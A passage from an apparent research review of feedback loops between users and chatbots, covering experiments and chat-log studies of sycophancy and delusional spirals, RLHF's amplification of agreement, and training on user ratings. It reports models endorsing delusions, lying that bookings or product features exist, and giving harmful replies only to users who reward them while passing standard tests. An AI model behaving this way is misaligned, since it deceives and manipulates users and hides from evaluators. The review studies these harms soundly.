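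In the imagined conflicts, readers saw only one reply, so a change in their beliefs could not affect later replies. In the live conversations, it could affect what the chatbot discussed, but the chatbot's instructions determined whether it took the participant's side. All three experiments therefore measure only how replies influence beliefs. The effect was smaller in the eight-turn conversations than after a single reply, but this doesn't show that longer conversations weaken the belief, because the eight-turn conversations were about participants' own conflicts, which people know much more about than imagined ones.

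### Repeated interaction

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) came closest to testing a full loop, although its AI systems made simple judgements and did not converse. In the main experiment, 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. An image classifier trained on these answers gave that response 65.3% of the time.

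The increase came from noise in the answers. When the researchers trained the classifier on accurate labels with a 3-point tilt towards "more sad", it reproduced that tilt. When they used random labels with the same tilt, it called every array sad. If the faces don't help predict the label, a classifier makes the fewest errors by always choosing the more common label.

A new group of people then judged each array, saw the classifier's answer, and could change their own. Even the answers they gave before seeing the classifier's gradually shifted. They said "more sad" 49.9% of the time at baseline, 50.7% in the first block of trials with the classifier and 61.4% in the last. There was no significant shift when people saw other humans' answers instead. Both the answers and their label mattered, since smaller shifts appeared when participants believed that the classifier was a person or that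 human answers came from an AI.

A tilt of 3.1 points in the first group thus led to one of 11.4 points in the last block, almost four times as large. This ratio is not a loop gain, because the third group's answers never went back into the classifier. To measure the gain, the researchers would have had to train a new classifier on those answers, show its judgements to more people, and check whether the tilt grew again. The ratio would also depend on how noisy the answers were. The design resembles the slow loop through training more than it resembles a conversation.

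A second task with 120 people showed that the same kind of learning can improve judgement. Participants estimated what percentage of a set of dots were moving right, then saw an algorithm's estimate. When the algorithm overestimated by about 25 points, participants' average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. When the algorithm was accurate, the average size of their errors in either direction fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two algorithms had equally large effects relative to baseline, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Both algorithms followed fixed rules, so participants could not influence them in return.

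In a longer experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns over three weeks. They asked it for advice on personal situations in which they were considering, or had already done, something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but not significantly more than those who used the neutral one. Certainty did not grow in any group over the three weeks, but the feeling of being understood by the chatbot did. By the end, the sycophantic group was nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51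 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people. If such users started to consult friends less, they would lose a source of outside evidence.

The lack of growth in certainty is reassuring, but the study was not designed to follow one belief across conversations. A participant's changed belief could affect the chatbot's later replies within a conversation, but the researchers cleared the chatbot's history before the next conversation. Participants also picked a topic from a list of 16 each time, whereas Allan Brooks kept returning to one theory.

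### Conversations that weaken false beliefs

Conversations with an AI can also produce lasting reductions in belief in conspiracy theories, as Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues then tested whether the same method can raise belief, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. A separate fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false.

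| Chatbot | Change after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The chatbots were allowed to invent evidence, except in the third row of the table. On average, chatbots arguing against the theory, and so for the truth, were not clearly more persuasive than those supporting the theory, but they more often produced very large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favour. GPT-5.2, which is not in the table, usually argued against the theory even when told to support it, and belief in it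 fell by 14 points.

Requiring accurate claims cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds without significantly weakening the arguments against conspiracies. Part of this reduction came from conversations in which GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory and belief fell. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of its usual effect. Even without the requirement, belief rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims. Like Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, this supports the prediction that a chatbot can mislead people by choosing which true claims to present.

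The new beliefs were easy to correct. After the chatbot with safeguards removed argued for a theory, a second conversation rebutted its false claims, and belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation. But these beliefs were only minutes old, and participants had just learned that the first chatbot might have lied to them. A belief built up over weeks and acted on may be much harder to correct.

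In all four experiments, the participant's messages could change which arguments the chatbot used, but its instructions fixed which side it took. The experiments therefore measure the chatbot's influence well and allow a rough comparison with the theory. With safeguards removed, the chatbot raised average belief from about 55% to 69%, or 0.58 in log-odds, over four or five messages from the participant. This is about 0.13 per message, a third of the 0.41 that each reply adds for Chandra and colleagues' naive user. Some people were much easier to persuade than others. Costello and colleagues estimated that the two kinds of conversation would leave the same person's belief 17.5 points apart for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 points apart for the most movable quarter. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions, while frequent users of AI changed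 theirs less.

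## Detecting mutual influence in real conversation logs

Most of the experiments described so far fix which side the chatbot takes, so they can't show a user and a chatbot influencing each other freely. Provoking delusions to watch the loop form would be unethical, so Mehta and colleagues analysed 390,447 messages from existing conversations, taken from 19 people who had delusional episodes while using chatbots. They tried to work out who had influenced whom.

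### The logs and their labels

The 19 people donated their logs through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel a chatbot has harmed them, or through contacts in the media. Ten mainly used GPT-4o and one mainly used GPT-5. The model is unknown for the other eight.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often users and chatbots endorsed delusions. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score each message from 0 to 10 on how clearly it endorsed something impossible or extremely implausible, with the three preceding messages as context. They counted scores of 7 or more as endorsements. The scoring instructions excluded common beliefs such as astrology. By this count, users endorsed a delusion in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots in 28.6% of theirs.

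The labels contain many errors. When human raters checked a sample, they confirmed 75% of the endorsements that Gemini had found in chatbot messages and 67% of those in user messages. But the sample had only 20 chatbot messages and 20 user messages. The 67% is 8 out of 12, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 86%. All three raters agreed on only 13 of the 20 user messages.

### Influence that builds up and fades

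In Mehta and colleagues' statistical model, each endorsement makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades with time. For a user's message, the equation is

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = baseline + β₁ · z₁ + β₂ · z₂

Here z₁ is the influence that has built up from the chatbot's endorsements, and z₂ is the influence from the user's own. The coefficients β₁ and β₂ convert them into log-odds. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages, so there are four paths in all. On each path, the stored influence changes once per turn:

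z(now) = e^(−λ) · [ z(one turn ago) + new endorsements ]

A larger λ means faster fading, and the half-life is ln(2)/λ. A turn here is a message by the speaker whose behaviour the equation predicts. Every z resets to zero when a new conversation begins, so the model leaves out anything that stored memory carries over.

To test whether the chatbot's endorsements help predict the user's, the researchers also fitted a version without the chatbot-to-user path, in which the chatbot can echo the user but never affects her. The full version fitted much better, with a log-likelihood of −128,698.67 against −130,192.91. Twice the difference is 2,988, and chance alone would rarely produce a value above 8.

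The improvement is certain, but it is small for any one message. Removing the path affects only the predictions for the 180,921 user messages. On average, the full version assigns a probability about 0.8% higher, in relative terms, to what the user actually did (for example, 85.7% instead of 85%).

### What the estimates imply

The table gives the estimates, followed by the effects they imply for a single endorsement. These are the effects, in log-odds, on each of the influenced speaker's next three messages. The last column shows the accumulated influence on each path, averaged over the logs.

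| Path | Coefficient β | Half-life in turns | First message | Second message | Third message | Average built-up influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| User to herself | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

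When a user endorses a delusion, the log-odds that the next reply does so rise by 5.68 × e^(−1.51) = 1.25. From the average baseline, that takes the chance from 7% to 21%. An endorsing reply raises the user's log-odds by only 1.25 × e^(−0.86) = 0.53, which takes her chance from 5% to 8%. But her influence fades faster. The two are equal after

ln(5.68 / 1.25) / (1.51 − 0.86) = 2.3 turns

so by the third message the chatbot's influence on her is the larger one.

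The chatbot's influence on the user lasts longer than the user's influence on the chatbot. But summed over all later turns, one endorsement of a delusion by the user adds 1.6 to the chatbot's log-odds of endorsing one, while one by the chatbot adds only 0.9 to the user's. The chatbots still had more influence overall, because they endorsed delusions more than twice as many times as the users did.

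Mehta and colleagues' main finding is that the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest of the four influences. It multiplied the odds of an endorsement by more than seven in about a quarter of chatbot messages. They estimate that if a chatbot has endorsed a delusion in ten consecutive replies while the user endorsed nothing, its own history raises the chance that the next reply does the same from 7% to 77%. The researchers conclude that users cause sharp rises in delusional content and chatbots then sustain it. They also suggest that a chatbot's consistency with its earlier replies matters more than sycophancy, which gets most of the public blame.

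Part of this lead comes from frequency, since the chatbots endorsed delusions in nearly twice as large a share of their messages as the users did. Each chatbot endorsement is also about a third more influential. Over all later turns, one endorsement adds 4.0 on the chatbot's own path and 3.0 on the user's. The chatbots' higher rate of endorsement could be a product of the loop or have some other cause.

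The estimates also allow a rough check on whether the loop is damped. Near the average rates of endorsement, they imply that one endorsement by the chatbot leads directly to about 0.82 more by the chatbot and 0.12 by the user, while one by the user leads directly to about 0.39 more by the user and 0.33 by the chatbot. The damping condition has the same form for these totals as for influences over a single turn. The product of the cross-influences, 0.12 × 0.33 = 0.04, is less than (1 − 0.39) × (1 − 0.82) = 0.11, so the loop is damped on average even in these extreme cases. However, the chatbot's influence on its own later replies is close to 1, and it reaches 1 when the chatbot is endorsing delusions in about half its replies, so such a stretch could sustain itself for a long time.

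### Prediction without influence

All of this assumes that the estimates measure influence. Comparing the two versions is a form of Granger causality test. One series "Granger-causes" a second if predictions of the second improve when they use the first's past as well as the second's own. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker than proof of cause, because something outside the model could drive both series.

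A chatbot's replies could predict a user's messages well without affecting them, because both depend on the subject of the conversation. Suppose a user spends half her turns on a theory about a sentient chatbot and half on planning meals. When the theory is the subject, she endorses it in 50% of her messages and the chatbot endorses it in 90% of its replies, each regardless of what the other just said. Neither endorses it while discussing meals. Now consider only the cases where her previous message did not endorse the theory. If the chatbot's reply to that message endorsed it, her next message will do so 50% of the time. If the reply did not, her next message will endorse it about 2% of the time, because the subject is probably meals.

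Research on whether habits spread between friends has long had the same problem. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes how people with a social tie also tend to share surroundings that affect them both. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that even a difference between the coefficients in the two directions can't identify cause. So the much larger coefficient from user to chatbot doesn't prove that users lead.

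A long-lasting subject would also look like strong self-influence, which makes the main finding especially vulnerable. The user's estimated influence on the chatbot has a half-life of less than one turn, which is odd because the chatbot rereads her old messages before each reply. The estimates may attribute to the chatbot's own earlier replies an effect that comes from user messages still in the context. Mehta and colleagues could test for a shared subject by letting the baseline drift within each conversation and checking how much of the four influences remains.

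Gemini's access to the three preceding messages can also distort its labels. If a user writes "yes, exactly, go on", Gemini may label this as endorsing a delusion only when the previous reply was delusional. Gemini was instructed to use earlier messages only to clarify the meaning, but the meaning of a reply like this one depends on them. The three messages before a user's message usually include the chatbot's last two replies, which account for an estimated 82% of the chatbot's total influence on the user. An estimated 95% of the user's influence on the chatbot falls within the matching window. Labelling errors could therefore account for much of the apparent cross-influence. They explain less of the self-influence, about three-quarters of which comes from messages outside the context Gemini was given. Relabelling every message without context would be a cheap way to test this.

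The researchers kept only logs that showed delusions, from people who had reported harm. Someone who dismissed a chatbot's delusional replies would have had no reason to join a support group. Leaving such people out probably makes chatbots look more influential than they usually are. The sample is also lopsided, since one person supplied 31% of the messages and two supplied almost half.

ChatGPT lets users regenerate a reply they don't like. Moore and colleagues had to reduce each conversation to one thread, normally the one the user had continued. If a user discards a sceptical reply and keeps an agreeable one, the log shows the chatbot endorsing a belief just before the user does, even though the user held that belief before the chatbot replied.

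Experiments can determine causation in the chatbot's half of the loop, and laboratory tests have already shown that a model's earlier replies change its later ones. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed 589 excerpts from 18 of the donors' logs. For each user message, a newer model read the real conversation up to that point and wrote its own reply. GPT-5.4 showed delusion-related behaviour in 15.6% of cases, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o. The rate in the original replies was 86.2%, but the researchers had picked excerpts that showed such behaviour, so even the same model would be expected to show less of it on a second try.

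Adding 100 earlier messages to the context raised the rate for GPT-5.4 by about 4 percentage points, after controlling for how often the earlier replies showed the same behavior. Length therefore seems to matter for some reason besides the chatbot repeating its earlier behavior. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 messages raised the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Like any replay test, this one can't measure the effect on users.

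### How common are such conversations?

In the donated logs, Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages. They also labeled 37.5% of chatbot messages as giving the user or her ideas grand significance, but that figure is probably too high, because human raters confirmed only 4 of the 13 such labels in their sample. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. The study has no comparison group of unharmed users, so it can't show which of these patterns are signs of danger. Jared Moore, the lead researcher, told the news site Futurism that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*).

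Severe distortion is rare in ordinary conversations. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1.5 million Claude conversations and rated 0.076% of them, or roughly 1,100, as severe for distorting the user's picture of reality. The true number may be slightly higher, because their first filter kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe warning signs. More than 95% of the later ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, which is accurate enough to estimate roughly how common severe cases are but not to separate "moderate" from "severe" reliably.

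These are rates per conversation, so they don't show how many people are affected. The 1,100 conversations could come from 1,100 people or from far fewer who kept returning to the same belief. One of the 19 donors had 984 conversations. OpenAI's estimate of psychosis or mania among its weekly users does count people, but it includes those whose symptoms don't involve a chatbot. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes the company's accompanying figure for messages, 0.01%.

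The problem may have been growing. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions rose, even within the riskiest subjects, with the sharpest increase around June 2025. The researchers can't say why. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

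In a sample not selected for harm, users influenced the chatbot more than it influenced them. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports an experiment in which 266 people either discussed controversial topics with a chatbot or read fixed statements. Their opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's stated position shifted more, towards theirs. Personalising the chatbot increased both shifts. This fits the larger user-to-chatbot coefficient in the donated logs, and it suggests that for most people the chatbot's influence on them is the weaker part of the loop.

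### A protocol for developers

A developer has two advantages over these researchers, which are access to ordinary conversations for comparison and the ability to change the replies. To use them, it would need to log:

- the order of messages, the model version, and any stored memories that entered the context
- discarded replies and edited messages, as well as the thread the user continued
- the subject of each message
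- two endorsement scores for each message, one from a labeller that sees the message alone and one from a labeller that also sees the context
- an identifier that reliably links one user's conversations, which the WildChat data lacked.

Three alarms take little compute to derive from these scores. The first tracks the chatbot's built-up influence on itself with a running number. After each reply, the number goes up by 1 if the reply endorsed an implausible claim, and is then multiplied by 0.76. By Mehta and colleagues' estimates, three endorsing replies in a row multiply the odds of a fourth by more than seven. The developer should re-estimate these values on its own traffic, because they come from 19 people who were harmed. The second alarm goes off when the user's score and the chatbot's both rise over, say, 20 messages, using the scores made without context. The third goes off when a user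 asks for a reality check and gets another endorsement, as Allan Brooks did dozens of times.

Most alarms will be false because severe conversations are rare. If a detector caught 90% of severe conversations and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, only about 1 in 16 flagged conversations would be severe at the rate in the Claude data. Each alarm should therefore be followed by a slower, more accurate check, and the response should be to reconsider the chatbot's next reply, not to restrict the user's account. Mehta and colleagues warn against using their labels for diagnosis, screening or automated enforcement.

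Establishing cause requires randomisation. When an alarm sounds, the system could randomly send either its normal draft or a revised reply that engages with the claim without endorsing it. Researchers would then score the user's next messages without seeing which reply the user had received. If users would otherwise endorse a delusion in 15% of those messages, and the estimated influence is right, removing the model's endorsement should cut this to about 9%. Reliably detecting a drop of that size would take roughly 540 users in each group, and many more if most of the alarms were false.

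Randomising one of the chatbot's replies measures its influence on the user. To test whether the user then influences the chatbot, the researchers could replace the randomised reply with the same neutral text in every log, keep each user's real next message, and have the chatbot answer again. Any remaining difference between the groups in the chatbot's answers must have come through the users' messages.

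Such a trial is defensible only while the developer doesn't know which reply is better. Users should have agreed to take part, and anyone who mentions suicide or violence should get the safest available reply instead of a random one. Where even this is too risky, the developer can use the randomness already present in chatbots' replies for a weaker version of the experiment. It can generate, say, 20 new replies to each logged context, count how often they endorse the claim, and then compare users whose contexts were equally likely to produce an endorsement but only some of whom received one. The subject of the conversation then no longer confounds the comparison, though endorsing replies may also differ in other ways, such as warmth or length.

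Detecting these loops poses a considerable risk to privacy. Sharma and colleagues analyzed only single conversations and published summaries of groups, which protects users but hides any loop that runs through memory or over several weeks. Linking a user's conversations reveals those loops but also creates something close to a psychiatric record, even if the developer deletes the text and keeps only the scores. Mehta and colleagues point out that someone could use the same methods to find vulnerable users and keep them talking.

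Removing names doesn't make a long conversation anonymous, because the details of someone's life can still identify them. For *DelusionEval*, software replaced names and other identifiers, then eight researchers checked the excerpts by hand and kept most of them to 20 messages or fewer. Moore and colleagues thought it infeasible to anonymise the longer histories reliably and did not release them. A developer could compute the scores inside its own systems, delete the text soon afterwards, and give outside researchers only the labels. Those researchers could use the labels to refit the four-path model, but they could not check whether the labels were right.

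## Training objectives that reward agreement or influence

A training objective, the quantity that training pushes a model to increase, can raise the loop gain in two ways. It can reward the model for agreeing with whatever the user has just said, which increases the user's influence on the model. It can also reward the model for changing the user so that later rewards are easier to get, which increases the model's influence on the user. Since the gain depends on the product of these influences, raising either one can turn a damped loop into a growing one.

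### How training magnifies a preference for agreement

RLHF usually raises the reward model's score while limiting how far the chatbot moves from the model it started as. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this does to agreement with a user's false belief. Training maximises

average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model)

Here τ is the regularisation strength, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A small τ lets training change the model more. The model that does best on this objective gives each reply its original probability times e^(reward/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. It follows that

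change in agreement = Cov(agreement, e^(reward/τ)) / mean of e^(reward/τ)

When training changes the model only slightly, the share of replies that endorse the false belief changes by roughly Cov(agreement, reward)/τ. Agreement is 1 for a reply that endorses the belief and 0 for any other, the covariance is over the replies the starting model would write, and a larger τ means a smaller change. Agreement therefore rises if agreeing replies score higher on average. This can happen without anyone intending to reward agreement, for example if agreeing replies score higher only because they sound kinder.

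Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief half the time, every agreeing reply scores 0.4 more than every correcting one, and τ is 0.2. Training multiplies the 1-to-1 odds of agreement by e^(0.4/0.2), or about 7.4, so the trained model agrees about 88% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, a common way of turning comparisons into rewards, a gap of 0.4 means that raters preferred the agreeing reply only about 60% of the time, so training has amplified their preference.

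The result depends on how consistent the model's answers were before training. If it had agreed only 1% of the time, the same training would have raised that to 7%. Models should therefore shift less toward agreement on facts they reliably get right than on questions such as what a partner's silence means.

Raters can favour answers that agree with the user, whichever side of a question the user takes. If they favour agreement by a gap of 0.4 on both sides, the trained model endorses a claim 88% of the time to a user who asserts it and 12% of the time to one who denies it. Before training, the model endorsed the claim 50% of the time to both users. The reward therefore created all of this dependence on the user, which is *c* in the linear model.

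Average rewards can be a poor guide to what happens when training pushes hard, because the exponential favours the highest scores. Suppose correcting replies all score 0.2, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth scores 1, for an average of 0.1. With τ at 2, training reduces agreement slightly, from 50% to 49%. With τ at 0.2, training pushes harder and agreement rises to 85%. A developer who tried only gentle training would have wrongly predicted that harder training also reduces agreement.

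Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a wrong suggestion from the user, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions. For each prompt, they compared the scores of 64 replies that endorsed the error with the scores of 64 that corrected it. The endorsing replies scored higher on about 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, agreement rose on the prompts where endorsement had scored higher and fell on the others.

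These reward models favoured correction on most prompts, yet the model was more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before it. This can happen because the drift depends on the size of the reward gaps as well as the number of prompts that have one. So although Sharma and colleagues found a near-zero average effect for an Anthropic reward model, the reward could still favour agreement on some prompts.

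Raters might prefer agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it. They also derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the drift toward it.

### The GPT-4o update

Training on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can reward agreement with users, since the person who rates a response is usually the person who wrote the message. OpenAI believes that adding a reward based on these ratings, along with other changes, made the main reward signal less effective at limiting sycophancy in the April 2025 GPT-4o update.

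The covariance result shows how that could happen. OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight, and the combined reward gap is the weighted sum of the gaps on each signal. Suppose agreeing replies score 0.3 lower on the main signal and 0.5 higher on user clicks. If clicks have half the weight of the main signal, the combined gap is −0.05 and training still discourages agreement. If the weight on clicks rises to four-fifths of the main signal's and the scores stay the same, the gap becomes +0.1 and training encourages agreement.

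OpenAI says only that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and "likely" amplified the shift. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI doesn't report how heavily it weighted user ratings or measure how much they contributed, so the episode is weaker evidence against using them than many retellings suggest.

OpenAI's April release is better evidence about testing. The company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. Those user trials relied partly on thumbs-up clicks, which were also part of the training signal, so they were unlikely to expose a fault in that signal. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions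 late on Sunday, and began the full rollback on Monday.

### Training for warmth

Training can also increase agreement without a reward model. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content, then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

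The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, which is less than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. When the user stated a wrong answer, the gap was 11 points. About 7 of those points were there without any stated belief, so only about 4 reflect a greater tendency to agree with the user. The rest is a general loss of accuracy, which can mislead users but doesn't by itself make the model more responsive to their beliefs.

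Sadness widened the gap to 11.9 points, the largest effect of any context the researchers tried. This could add another path to the loop, because a user who comes to believe that her partner despises her will probably sound sad, and a warm model may then be less accurate about the subject that upset her. But the study used factual questions, and nobody has traced this path through a conversation.

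Three of the models also went through the same training with replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. Changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so further training alone doesn't explain the harm. But the warm rewrites included validating language as well as empathy and informal wording, and may have taught agreement along with tone. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, suspect that the way the training data is constructed causes a related problem, in which warm models tend to give in to requests for harmful output. Pairing disagreeable users with warm, calming replies in the training data reduced this problem. A similar change might teach models warmth without teaching them to agree with false beliefs.

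### Rewards a system can raise by changing its users

A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better, but also by changing its users, or driving some of them away, until those who remain are easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for any change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer. Researchers who study performative stability examine whether retraining under such a shift eventually stabilizes, while Krueger and colleagues ask whether a system will learn to improve its score by causing the shift.

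In one simple test, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. An agent that cooperates loses 0.5 points now and gains 1 point in the next round. If training counts only the current round, the agent should never cooperate, because the benefit comes too late to count. Agents trained with basic learning methods almost never cooperated.

The next experiment added population-based training, which runs many copies of an agent and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents now often cooperated, although the reward for each round had not changed. Copies that had cooperated earlier were receiving the benefits at the time of selection, so they were more likely to survive. In a simulated news recommender, the same method improved accuracy faster but also made users' interests drift further. Drift was built into that simulation, so this shows only that selection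 increased it.

Chatbot developers do something similar when they try several versions on users and release the one whose users are happiest or return most often. Even if training scored every reply separately, a version that had made its users easier to please would have an advantage. The effect is probably weak when a company compares only a few versions, since Krueger and colleagues saw more cooperation with larger populations of models and more frequent selection.

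A harder problem arises when the system can change the standard by which people judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets the reward depend on a person's current state of mind, including beliefs as well as preferences. In its main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who would at first rate this at −100. Once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further exposure at +100. If leaving him alone earns 0, influencing him earns a total of −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings over three or more steps will therefore convert him.

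An objective that uses only Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out sceptical of the theories. If he already believes them, the best policy is to keep him believing, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Asking him again later may not help, because by then he may want more of the same content. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits influence people may not want or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice. These results describe the best policy under each objective, and whether ordinary training finds such a policy is an empirical question.

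### Training on simulated and real users

For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to encourage drug use and violence in therapy-like chats when users wanted encouragement, and to agree with extreme political views. It also learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed.

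Even when only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave harmful replies to them while behaving well with everyone else. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Mixing safety data into the training did little to prevent this. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some cases, but in the booking task the trained model replaced its lies with subtler attempts to talk users out of booking.

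In most of these experiments, the model was rewarded immediately for agreement or deception. The therapy and political conversations had a single turn, so the model could not have gained by influencing how a user would behave later. The closest test of that incentive was a two-turn task in which a user wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who tried it had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards, and the model learned to play down the risks so that more users would try it. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, but it was unstable and produced no significant further harm. They attribute this to their training method, so the result is weak evidence about what better methods would do.

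Meta has since trained chatbots on real users' reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a reward model that predicts whether a user will leave a heart on a reply. Users do so for about one message in a thousand. They trained chatbots with this reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving it either a small or a larger weight, and tested each chatbot on at least a million prompts. Hearts became 9.7% more common with the small weight and 28% more common with the larger one.

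The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell somewhat, and the heart reward sometimes gave lower scores to correct refusals. When training optimized too strongly for hearts, the model kept ending replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often leave a heart as they say goodbye. This confirms that models exploit quirks in real users' ratings, as they did in the simulations. But Han and colleagues did not report whether the model agreed with false beliefs more often, or whether it treated vulnerable users differently.

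### How far ahead the reward looks

Rewarding each reply separately removes a model's incentive to shape a user for the sake of later replies, as long as nothing else selects for long-term results. The model still has an incentive to agree, because agreement is rewarded immediately, and an incentive to influence the rating itself. As Carroll and colleagues point out, people rate a reply after reading it, so flattery, an air of authority or a convenient omission can raise its score.

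Longer horizons make more kinds of influence possible and give the system time to make up for an initial loss, as with Bob. They can also account for harm that a short horizon misses. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but makes users distrust later recommendations. A system that counts only the next click will keep showing it, but may stop if it counts clicks over a longer period. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

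The effect of rewarding a chatbot for whole conversations depends on what the reward measures. Allan Brooks's 300 hours would have scored very well on time spent chatting, but badly on his opinion of the conversation after Gemini dismissed his discovery. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether that reduces sycophancy depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. Meta chose hearts partly because new users who left more of them were more likely to be active in their second week, but people in the middle of a delusional spiral are also more likely to stay active.

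Later ratings can be much better than immediate ones when the user has learned something in between. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from a simulated customer. The customer rated one assistant straight after the conversation and the other after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase. The researchers then had 200 people shop using replies from one assistant or the other.

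| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first assistant had learned to make false claims about products, such as that a television had a feature it lacked. People could not tell the assistants apart until they found out what they had bought.

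People can discover such a lie after a purchase, but many beliefs are never tested that way, which may be why Claude users gave high ratings even when they had apparently adopted a false belief. If a chatbot convinces someone that her partner's silence means contempt, asking her to rate the advice a month later may only measure how convinced she still is. Waiting longer helps if she has heard from her partner in the meantime, but if she has heard mainly from the chatbot, she is in Bob's position, and her later rating rewards the chatbot for convincing her.

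## Training objectives that damp the loop

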